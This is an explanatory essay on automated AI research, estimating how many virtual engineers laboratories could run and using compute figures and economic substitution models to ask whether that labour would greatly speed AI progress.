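# Automated AI research: could a million virtual software engineers speed up AI development?

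## The argument and where it came from

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The companies with the most capable models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), already give part of this work to the models. The models write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body for advanced AI, calls this growing delegation "AI R&D automation" in its *Technical primer*, published in November 2026.

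Some forecasters expect automated AI research to make AI progress much faster. They argue that once an AI system can do the job of a software engineer or an AI researcher, the laboratory that owns it can run as many copies, or "virtual engineers", as its computers can support. A leading laboratory employs a few thousand people, so adding a million virtual engineers should let it build better AI much sooner.

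### Four premises

That short version runs together four claims, and a reader can accept some of them while doubting others.

1. AI systems can do the engineering and the research at the level of an expert. If they cannot, people have to do whatever is left over, and the whole process moves at the speed of those people.
2. A laboratory can run very many copies at once. If it can afford only a few hundred, it has made some good hires and little else changes.
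3. Much more of this labour makes software progress much faster. Software progress means improvement in AI from better algorithms, data and training methods, with the amount of computing hardware held fixed. If extra labour does not buy much of it, perhaps because every idea needs a test and the test machines are busy, most of the virtual engineers wait in a queue.
4. Diminishing returns do not soon eat up the gain. If they do, the laboratory gets a burst of progress, finds the easy improvements, and slows down again.

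Expert-level AI systems, many copies of them and a real return on extra labour are enough to speed up AI development greatly. For progress to keep getting faster, with each improvement helping to produce the next, that return must also stay high enough as research continues. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) named this outcome a "software intelligence explosion", meaning ever faster AI progress from better software, without more hardware.

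Experts disagree about which premise is weakest. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the question with people from AI companies, government and universities. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that those with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other a slower climb to an early plateau. They describe several scenarios behind the split. In the "explosion" scenario, all four premises hold, and AI's boost to research grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond. In the "fizzle" scenario, automation also spreads, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next. Another scenario applies Amdahl's law from computer science, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less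 and less once the other parts limit the overall speed. AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still devise the research programmes and operate the data centres. In the "expanding pie" scenario, automation keeps succeeding, but people keep finding that further progress needs some new contribution only they can make.

The workshop found that early evidence could settle surprisingly little of this. If AI takes over more research tasks each year, a believer in the explosion sees a feedback loop speeding up. A sceptic can reply that companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and will only reach a bottleneck sooner. Until a bottleneck slows progress, nobody can tell whether one exists.

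### From Good to the laboratories' targets

In 1965, I. J. Good, a mathematician and early computer scientist who had worked with Alan Turing, described how AI could speed up its own development. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good's argument involves a single machine, while the newer argument starts with a system only as good as a human expert and relies on running many copies of it.

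By 2023 the worry had appeared in OpenAI's early Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for judging the risks of new models. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* recounts that the framework warned of a model that improves itself and so becomes able to improve itself further.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known modern form in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The relevant chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, opens with Good's passage. Aschenbrenner argued that AI does not have to automate everything, only AI research. This was his answer to the common objection that AI will be bad at something, such as robotics or laboratory biology. He said AI researchers can do their whole job on a computer: they read the literature, think of a question, write the experiment, interpret the result, and repeat. He expected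 a laboratory to run millions of copies of an automated researcher, perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people, and to make ten years of algorithmic progress in one.

He estimated that a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, because the virtual researchers would have hardly any more computers to experiment on than the human ones had. He called this limit the most important bottleneck, but argued that better intuition and fewer bugs would still let the virtual researchers get ten times as much out of each experiment. He also thought the one-time jump in effort was so large that it would carry progress a long way despite diminishing returns, even if it could not sustain itself forever.

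Some of his supporting arguments are weaker than others. To show that AI could do the research, he pointed out how simple many breakthroughs look. Residual connections, for instance, just add a layer's input back to its output. But a simple result can be hard to find, and a short formula doesn't mean that many people would have found it. He also passed on an objection that he thought was perhaps the most compelling he had heard. His friend James Bradbury asked why the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories. One can answer that academics lack the laboratories' hardware, but that concedes that researchers without hardware do not achieve much.

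The idea of a million virtual software engineers comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. His February 2025 essay *Three Observations* described a software engineering agent (an AI system that works through a task over many steps) and asked readers to picture it as a junior colleague. "Now imagine 1,000 of them," he wrote. "Or 1 million of them." The agent he imagined could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days, but it would not have the biggest new ideas, would need a lot of supervision, and would be surprisingly bad at some things. He also imagined such agents in every field of knowledge work. He expected faster science, but did not say in that passage how much faster AI itself would improve.

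Altman and Aschenbrenner were imagining different workforces. Aschenbrenner told his readers to imagine 100 million copies of one of OpenAI's best researchers, rather than 100 million junior interns, which he expected to arrive earlier. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, likewise has top scientists in mind. He told Transformer that the people behind the biggest innovations today might number only in the "double digits". A million copies of such scientists would be an enormous increase over that group, but a smaller one over the thousands of engineers who support it. A million juniors would not add anyone to the group of top scientists.

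OpenAI has since announced the goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as Toner and colleagues note. Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached an earlier stage, an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The description is close to the junior colleague Altman had described nineteen months earlier, though the judgement that the system meets it is OpenAI's own.

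The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company strongly expects the current pace to lead to recursive self-improvement, according to *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026). The term means AI systems building better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Definitions differ in how much human involvement they allow. Pachocki uses the term loosely, to mean that AI increasingly helps to improve its successors. On a loose enough reading, the process began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Mint that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. The AI Security Institute reserves the term for full automation, with no human intervention needed.

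Nobody has publicly shown the strict version. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, found in October 2026 that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A month later, the AI Security Institute wrote to the British prime minister that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

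### How a laboratory builds a model

Whether many competent junior engineers would help depends on what the work involves. A new model begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a new source of training data, or a different way of rewarding good answers. Somebody turns each idea into code. The laboratory then tests it, mostly on small models, and extrapolates from the results to guess what would happen at full size. These models can be very small. Aschenbrenner points out that the first Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took eight processors and a few days to train.

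Ideas that survive go into the large training run. Pretraining adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until it predicts its training text well. Later stages train it on tasks and reward success, often inside simulated environments that engineers have to build. An employee of one AI company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using AI tools to make around a thousand such environments, far more than he could have written himself. Staff then evaluate what the finished model can do and whether it is safe to release, and the results prompt the next round of ideas.

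Toner and colleagues divide this labour between two jobs, which overlap in practice. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor running experiments, find bugs, make things run faster and assemble datasets. Their report ranks the work roughly by how hard it is for AI, from engineering to conducting experiments, then proposing them, then strategy and leadership. Full automation requires AI to handle even strategy and leadership. In January 2026, the report's contributors knew of no benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for either that work or proposing experiments.

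People disagree about how much of AI research is engineering. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in a newsletter on AI policy, describes the work as largely optimising complex software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces, and argues that a great deal of this reduces to writing software. If so, virtual engineers could take over most of the hours without ever having a big idea. The remaining work may be hard to automate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised. It also warns against guessing which jobs are safe, because designing new algorithms seemed safe until a Google DeepMind system called AlphaEvolve began doing it.

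More hardware also improves models, though the argument about virtual engineers mostly leaves it out. A laboratory can buy more and faster chips to train a larger model, but factories and power stations take years to build, however many programmers the laboratory has. Each tenfold increase in computing power also improves models less than the last. By Hyperdimensional's rough estimate, the first might raise a model's reliability from 90% to 99%, and the next only from 99% to 99.9%.

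Software progress lets existing chips do more. According to the same essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "compute multiplier" and puts the gain at about fourfold a year. Aschenbrenner estimated half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. At that rate, ten years of progress would make a chip about 100,000 times as effective, and he thought virtual researchers could deliver that gain in one year.

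Software progress still needs chips to test new ideas. Research compute is the computing power a laboratory uses to run experiments, rather than for the final training run or serving users. Virtual engineers also run on chips, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running more engineers and more experiments.

### Uplift, acceleration and the capabilities index

"Speed-up" is used for two different numbers. One is uplift, which is how many times more a researcher or engineer gets done with AI than without it. Anthropic surveyed 130 of its employees, and the typical answer was about four times as much output, which would be an uplift of four. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports this figure and Anthropic's warning that it probably overstates the true gain.

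Acceleration is how many times faster a laboratory's AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. It is normally smaller than uplift. For example, a project might take four days of coding and then four days of waiting for an experiment. An uplift of four on the coding cuts that part to one day, so the project takes five days instead of eight and goes 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. The engineer could start other projects during the wait, if there is enough research compute for those too.

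Measuring acceleration requires a scale for capability. A capabilities index provides one by combining a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. If a laboratory's best model gained eight points on such an index last year and sixteen this year, progress accelerated by a factor of two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR arrived at about that figure for Anthropic in November 2026, using March 2024 to October 2025 as the earlier period. The figure depends on how the index spaces its points and on benchmarks, which favour well-defined tasks. More chips or more staff can also produce an acceleration, so the figure alone doesn't show how much of it AI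 caused.

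## How many virtual engineers a laboratory could run

The number of virtual engineers a laboratory can run depends on how much computing power it has and how much each copy uses. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes a fairly predictable number of arithmetic operations. That gives a simple formula:

$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{usable operations per second}}{\text{operations per token} \times \text{tokens per second per worker}}$$

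The number of operations per token depends on the model's size. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and producing a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter in use. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only these "active" parameters count.

Suppose a laboratory sets aside 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. If it gets 30% of that speed in practice, it has 3 × 10^19 usable operations per second. Its model has 200 billion active parameters, so each token takes 4 × 10^11 operations. A virtual engineer that writes 75 tokens per second therefore needs 3 × 10^13 operations per second, and the laboratory could run one million of them at once.

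A model twice as large would halve the number of copies the laboratory could run. If the chips ran at 3% of their top speed instead of 30%, the laboratory could run only 100,000.

Forecasters reached numbers this large early on, because a laboratory with enough chips to train a large model can also run many copies of it at once. The essay *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of 300,000 simultaneous copies of GPT-4, each writing ten words per second. It also quotes Dario Amodei's forecast that by about 2027 the chips used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, at 10 to 100 times human speed.

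### Why chips fall short of their top speed

The 30% in the example is optimistic for much of the work agents do. To write a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and an H100 could do around 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A model writes one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. With a single user, the chip would fetch a parameter, do two operations with it, and wait for the next. Companies get around this by serving many users together, so that the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for all of them.

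This works less well for agents because their contexts are long. An agent's context is all the text it is working from, including the code it has read, the commands it has run and their results. The chip stores intermediate results from processing that text in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step. But each agent needs its own cache. The chip has to read that cache for every new token, and the cache takes up memory that could have held another agent's.

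Contexts grow beyond 100,000 tokens in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware test that replays real coding sessions. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use come from text already in the cache, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Cached text costs much less than new text, but it still occupies memory.

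The formula leaves out the computation needed to read new text. A chip processes this text efficiently because it can handle many tokens at once, but each token still takes about two operations per active parameter. An agent that reads 50,000 tokens of unfamiliar code and writes 5,000 tokens uses about eleven times as many operations as the formula gives.

In AA-AgentPerf results published by NVIDIA, one of its recent GB300 chips served 57.5 coding agents at once, while an older H200 served 1.4. By those figures, 100,000 H200s could run 140,000 agents and 100,000 GB300s could run 5.75 million. The GB300 is much faster at arithmetic, but far less than forty times faster, which shows how much memory matters.

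The performance gap between NVIDIA's H200 and GB300 chips depends on the model and on how quickly each agent has to respond. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By that index, a GB300 can do eight times the work of an H200. According to a Russian news report on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a GB300 running a real model achieved only about half of what the index predicted.

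### Aschenbrenner's 100 million

Aschenbrenner's estimate of 100 million automated researchers comes from a footnote in *Situational Awareness*. He worked from prices instead of counting operations:

1. By 2027 there are tens of millions of chips to run the researchers on, measured in equivalents of the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. His result implies about 30 million.
2. An hour on one of these chips costs about $1.
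3. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, cost $0.03 per thousand tokens. A dollar therefore buys about 33,000 tokens, and all the chips together produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
4. A person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. At that rate a trillion tokens an hour equals the thinking of about 170 million people, which he rounds to 200 million.
5. Half the chips go to experiments, which leaves 100 million.

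He assumed that the price per token would stay about the same as models grew, because efficiency gains had kept up so far. GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release. That was a reasonable guess for a rough estimate. But he counted the machines that would normally serve paying customers and set no chips aside for those customers.

The weakest input is the figure of 100 tokens a minute, which he called a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. It represents how fast a person thinks, but an AI system may need far more tokens than a person to do the same job.

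### Later estimates

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, tried to account for that difference. Writing for Epoch AI, they estimated what OpenAI could do with the chips it had in autumn 2025, which they put at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. They estimated that about 44% of these were running models and the rest were used for training and experiments. They assumed that the chips running models reached 5% to 30% of their top speed and that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, they made a second estimate from the number of messages people exchange with ChatGPT. This gave about 20 trillion tokens a day, and they settled on 19 trillion.

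They then converted tokens into workers in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. By that measure, the same tokens equal only 2.4 to 24 million workers. They combined the two results into a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

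Aschenbrenner's estimate depends just as much on the choice of conversion. He sets aside half the chips for experiments, and the rest would produce 500 billion tokens an hour. The table shows how many people that output would equal under each assumption.

| Tokens per hour of human work | Basis | Human equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | Thinking speed in Situational Awareness | about 83 million |
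| 30,000 | Thinking speed in Denain and colleagues | about 17 million |
| 100,000 | METR tasks, low end | 5 million |
| 1,000,000 | METR tasks, high end | 500,000 |

The lower rows are better evidence because they come from work a model did. Even half a million virtual engineers would be more than a hundred times the staff of a leading laboratory, so the hardware Aschenbrenner expected would still support a huge workforce, provided the AI systems can do the work.

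A newer Epoch AI estimate, Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), covers the whole world. Li and Bye calculated how many AI chips could be made through 2027 from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the scarce component that limits production, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. They count one continuously running session of a model as an agent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running the most capable models. The same chips could instead run about 1.9 billion agents using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because agents work nights and weekends, Li and Bye equate the top models' working hours to those of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

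No single laboratory will have all those chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If the three had the same share of the chips shipped through 2027 and used them only to run agents, they could run roughly 7 to 50 million between them.

Actual use inside a laboratory is much lower. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform, about 3% of a million. The comparison is loose because Anthropic counted agents in use on one platform, while the other figures estimate how many agents the hardware could support.

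Anthropic could probably afford many more than 30,000 agents. Li and Bye's figures imply that a given set of chips can run 11 to 58 times as many agents with the DeepSeek model as with a top model. Dividing NVIDIA's 57.5 agents per GB300 by those ratios gives about one to five agents per chip, so 30,000 agents would need between 6,000 and 30,000 chips. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, even 30,000 chips would cost $150,000 an hour. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour. On these rough numbers, the agents would take up around 3% of that spending or less.

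### Why a running copy is not yet a worker

If Anthropic can afford more agents than it runs, part of the reason may be that an extra agent is worth less than an extra employee. At 75 tokens per second, each copy in the opening example writes 270,000 tokens an hour. The million copies would equal 2.7 million workers if an hour of human work takes 100,000 tokens, but only 270,000 workers if it takes a million.

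Those figures also assume that the work is good. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported testing six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's capabilities index. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's work is research and analysis, so an AI laboratory's engineers might find the same models more useful. But if an agent fails some of the time, somebody also has to spend time finding out which attempts failed.

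By June 2026, human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If each agent finishes one piece of work an hour and a person needs ten minutes to check it, 30,000 agents need 5,000 reviewers, and a million agents need about 170,000. A laboratory can have agents check each other's work, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same mistakes. It can also check less, which is safer for a throwaway experiment than for the code that trains its next model.

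### More copies or faster copies

A laboratory can use the same chips to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones, but the fast copies do less work in total. Aschenbrenner used a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who estimated that a laboratory can replace k³ copies with one copy that runs k² times as fast. If k is 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, and total output falls to a fifth.

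From this, *Situational Awareness* concludes that a laboratory could run about a million researchers at roughly 100 times human speed. But the calculation seems to start from 100 million copies running at five times human speed, whereas the figure in the earlier footnote was 100 million people's worth of thinking at ordinary speed. That much thinking would need only 20 million copies at five times human speed. Applying Steinhardt's rule to those gives about 160,000 fast copies instead of a million.

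AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, also projects about a million copies, running at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. In this forecast, a leading company would need only 6% of its computing power to run them. The projection relies on specialised chips and on large efficiency gains during that year.

Epoch AI modelled the economics of running language models and found that delays in passing data between chips are a critical bottleneck on how fast each copy can run. In its analysis, speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling how quickly the chips can fetch data makes each copy about 26% faster. A language model with four times as many parameters runs at about half the speed.

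Speed is valuable because research happens in sequential steps. An engineer has to find a bug before fixing it, for example. One copy running at a hundred times human speed could do both much sooner than a hundred copies at human speed, which can't divide the task nearly as well. This is part of the parallelisation penalty, the loss that comes from having many researchers work at once. But fast copies still have to wait for experiments to finish.

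### Competition for chips

Agents run on the same chips that laboratories need for experiments, training and paying customers. Denain and colleagues estimate that more than half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to training and experiments. Most of the rest presumably served customers, who increasingly want the same kind of agents as the laboratories do. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that OpenAI's business customers were spending more on agents than on ChatGPT by April 2026. A laboratory that moves chips from customers to its own research gives up revenue it needs to buy more chips. If customers turn out not to want that many agents, which Li and Bye consider possible, the laboratories will have more chips to spare for research.

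The choice between running agents and running experiments is harder to avoid. Suppose the laboratory has only the 100,000 chips in the opening example for research. If it runs a million agents, no chips remain to test their ideas. If it divides the chips equally, it can run 500,000 agents and has 50,000 chips for experiments, or one for every ten agents. A human staff of 3,000 sharing those 50,000 chips would have about 17 each.

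## What economic models say about adding engineers

A laboratory that moves half its chips from experiments to virtual engineers gains only if the extra labour speeds up research by more than the lost experiments slow it down. Economists have formulas for this kind of trade-off, because a factory owner faces a similar one when hiring more workers without buying more machines.

The simplest formula is Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl about running programs on many processors. If a share p of a job becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

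$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

In the earlier example of a project that is half coding and half waiting, p is 0.5. Coding ten times as fast would make the project 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. AI would have to make 90% of a project's work instant to speed it up tenfold.

The share p is a share of the time a project takes, which can differ a lot from the share of the staff's working hours. Suppose a project takes ten days, and the team spends eight of them waiting for experiments to finish. Even if the engineers spend all their working time on code, instant coding would make the project only 1.25 times as fast. So even if software engineering takes up most of the working hours in AI research, automating it might not speed up the research much.

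Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep working the same way. A laboratory with unlimited coding labor would probably change its methods. It might check experiments much more carefully before running them, and so need fewer. To allow for this, economists use a formula in which one input can partly replace another.

### One formula for labour and compute

A production function gives the output that a company gets from its inputs. Models of automated research often use this one:

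$$R = \left[aL^{\rho} + (1-a)K^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

L is research labour, K is research compute, and R is research input, which combines the two. All three equal 1 today, so R = 2 means twice today's research input. The weight a is the percentage by which R rises when labour rises 1% from today's level.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is 0, a laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs one driver per lorry, and extra labour alone achieves nothing. If σ is between 0 and 1, labour and compute are complements, so extra labour helps at first, but the shortage of compute limits the total gain. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

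Suppose labour rises 1,000-fold, compute stays the same, and a is 0.5.

- If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. The labour term is 0.5/1,000, which is almost nothing, and the compute term is still 0.5. R is therefore 1/0.5005, or about 2. A billionfold rise in labour would also give about 2.
- If σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes R = L^a × K^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. R is the square root of 1,000, or about 32.
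- If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5. The labour term is half the square root of 1,000, or 15.8, and the compute term is 0.5. R is 16.3 squared, or about 266.

Just after labour rises, software progress speeds up by the same factor as R. This initial speed-up doesn't determine whether progress then keeps accelerating.

When σ is below 1, small differences in σ change the ceiling on R a lot. If a is 0.5, the ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5, about 6 when σ is 0.71, and 32 when σ is 0.83.

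Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a set of tasks, some done by AI and the rest by people. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and its labour is unlimited. In the special case where research needs the tasks in fixed proportions, it goes at most twice as fast, as in Amdahl's law, because the staff can concentrate on the remaining half. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit rises to about six times as fast, because a laboratory can partly make up for scarce human work by doing more of the automated kind. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it doesn't show whether experiments could keep up.

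The weight a also matters, and 0.5 may be too high. If a company spends its research money well, labour's share of that spending should roughly match a. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending. That would put a at about one-third, and with σ at 1 the thousandfold rise in labour would multiply R by 10 instead of 32.

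### The cost of many workers at once

In the formula so far, a thousand workers are a thousand times as useful as one. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which became known as Brooks's law. The newcomers need training, and everybody has more colleagues to keep informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a thousand people form almost 500,000. Researchers also duplicate each other's work without knowing it, and some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones.

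Economic models often account for this parallelisation penalty by raising labour to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, a thousandfold rise in labour counts as about a 32-fold rise. The 0.5 is a convenient assumption, and Ho and Whitfill note that the available data are too limited to estimate such exponents well.

The table shows how the example changes with the penalty, with a lower weight on labour, and with half the research chips used to run the virtual engineers. Each column makes one change to the basic case.

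| Elasticity σ | Basic case | Parallelisation penalty | Labour weight of one-third | Half the chips run engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 32 | 5.6 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 266 | 11 | 126 | 261 |

The penalty hardly matters when the elasticity σ is 0.5, because compute was already holding research back, but it removes almost all of the gain when σ is 2. Giving up half the chips makes little difference when σ is 2, but when σ is 0.5, it leaves research no faster than before even with a thousandfold increase in labour.

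The penalty might be larger for AI agents than for people. In July 2026, METR (2026) wrote that agents outperformed people on small budgets but fell behind on large ones, because the returns to spending on agents diminish faster. METR expects that to change at some point. One researcher in the interviews described below thought AI workers might coordinate better than people, since copies of one model share the same parameters.

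The penalty may still be too mild for a very large workforce, because it shrinks the contribution of each extra worker but never reduces it to zero. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard model of research therefore allows almost instant progress if the number of AI researchers grows fast enough. In reality, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could not finish their work in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments.

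The formula also treats labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The assumption seems wrong for choosing a research direction, though it may be a fair approximation for writing test code.

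### An attempt to measure the elasticity

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) published what they describe as the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected figures on staff, wages, training compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

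The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Computing became much cheaper over those years, so a large rise in compute per researcher would suggest that compute and researchers can easily replace each other. A small rise would suggest that companies need both.

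When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in the ordinary way, as the amount of calculation available for research, they got an elasticity of 2.58. Compute got cheaper, but companies used so much more of it per researcher that it took up a growing share of their spending. If labour and compute were complements, cheaper compute would have made researchers the scarce input, and the share going to wages should have grown instead.

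Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. This changed the estimated elasticity to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the standard error was 0.18, so the result is consistent with zero.

The estimates point in opposite directions because a unit of compute got cheaper, while an experiment near the size of the largest models got more expensive. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. If price is measured per experiment, the same spending pattern suggests that companies couldn't do without experiments, since they spent a growing share of their money on them even as the price rose.

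In the worked example, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research input 330-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but not at all if it is zero.

Some statistical evidence favors the experiments version. If only raw compute mattered, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, but it did. However, this version depends more heavily on the weakest data. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that if it did, this estimate "could be badly wrong". The assumption also makes this version's close fit weak evidence in its favor, because they calculated research compute from training compute and then used training compute to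 help explain it.

The one-third figure may be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The figures may differ partly because the sources define training differently. An error of the same size every year would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that drifted over time would.

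Whitfill and Wu reran the analysis with different samples and assumptions, and the gap between the two versions remained. But when they changed how they calculated the price of compute, the raw-compute estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, which seems generous, because an estimate below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes. With the lower estimate, research input in the worked example would rise about 16-fold instead of 330-fold. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. Whitfill and Wu's paper does show, however, that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments much smaller than the models they hope to improve.

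### What researchers say would hold them up

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current and former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that AI had replaced each employee with 30 equally skilled copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. In this scenario, the company had enough extra chips to run the copies, and its compute for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate.

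Most of the five said the main limit was the time it takes to run experiments. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Another listed many things the copies could improve, including the network's design and the choice of training data, but said each improvement would still need testing. Real-world data also came up as a limit, because a robot has to move through the world to collect its data, however quickly its designers think.

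Their guesses for the overall pace of AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times faster, and they stressed how uncertain they were. With a = 0.5 and no parallelisation penalty, the formula gives that range for elasticities between about 0.5 and 0.93. With a penalty of the size used in the table, even an elasticity of 2 would give only about a tenfold speedup. The guesses suggest that a huge rise in labour would bring a much smaller rise in the pace of progress, but we can't tell from them whether the shortage of chips or the difficulty of working in parallel is responsible.

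The interviews covered only five researchers, whom the interviewers found through their own professional networks. They also took place before laboratories had agents that could carry out long coding tasks, so the researchers were imagining a change they had seen very little of.

### The case that compute sets the limit

The main argument for a compute limit is that researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas will improve a model. Better engineers can waste less compute, but once they have removed the waste, the number of experiments they can run depends on the number of chips. Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last.

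Sceptics also use estimates from other industries. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) quotes an Epoch AI argument based on an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar and *a* were 0.5, no amount of labour could make software progress more than about six times as fast. Davidson says economists' estimates for the wider economy imply maximum speed-ups of between 2 and about 100 times.

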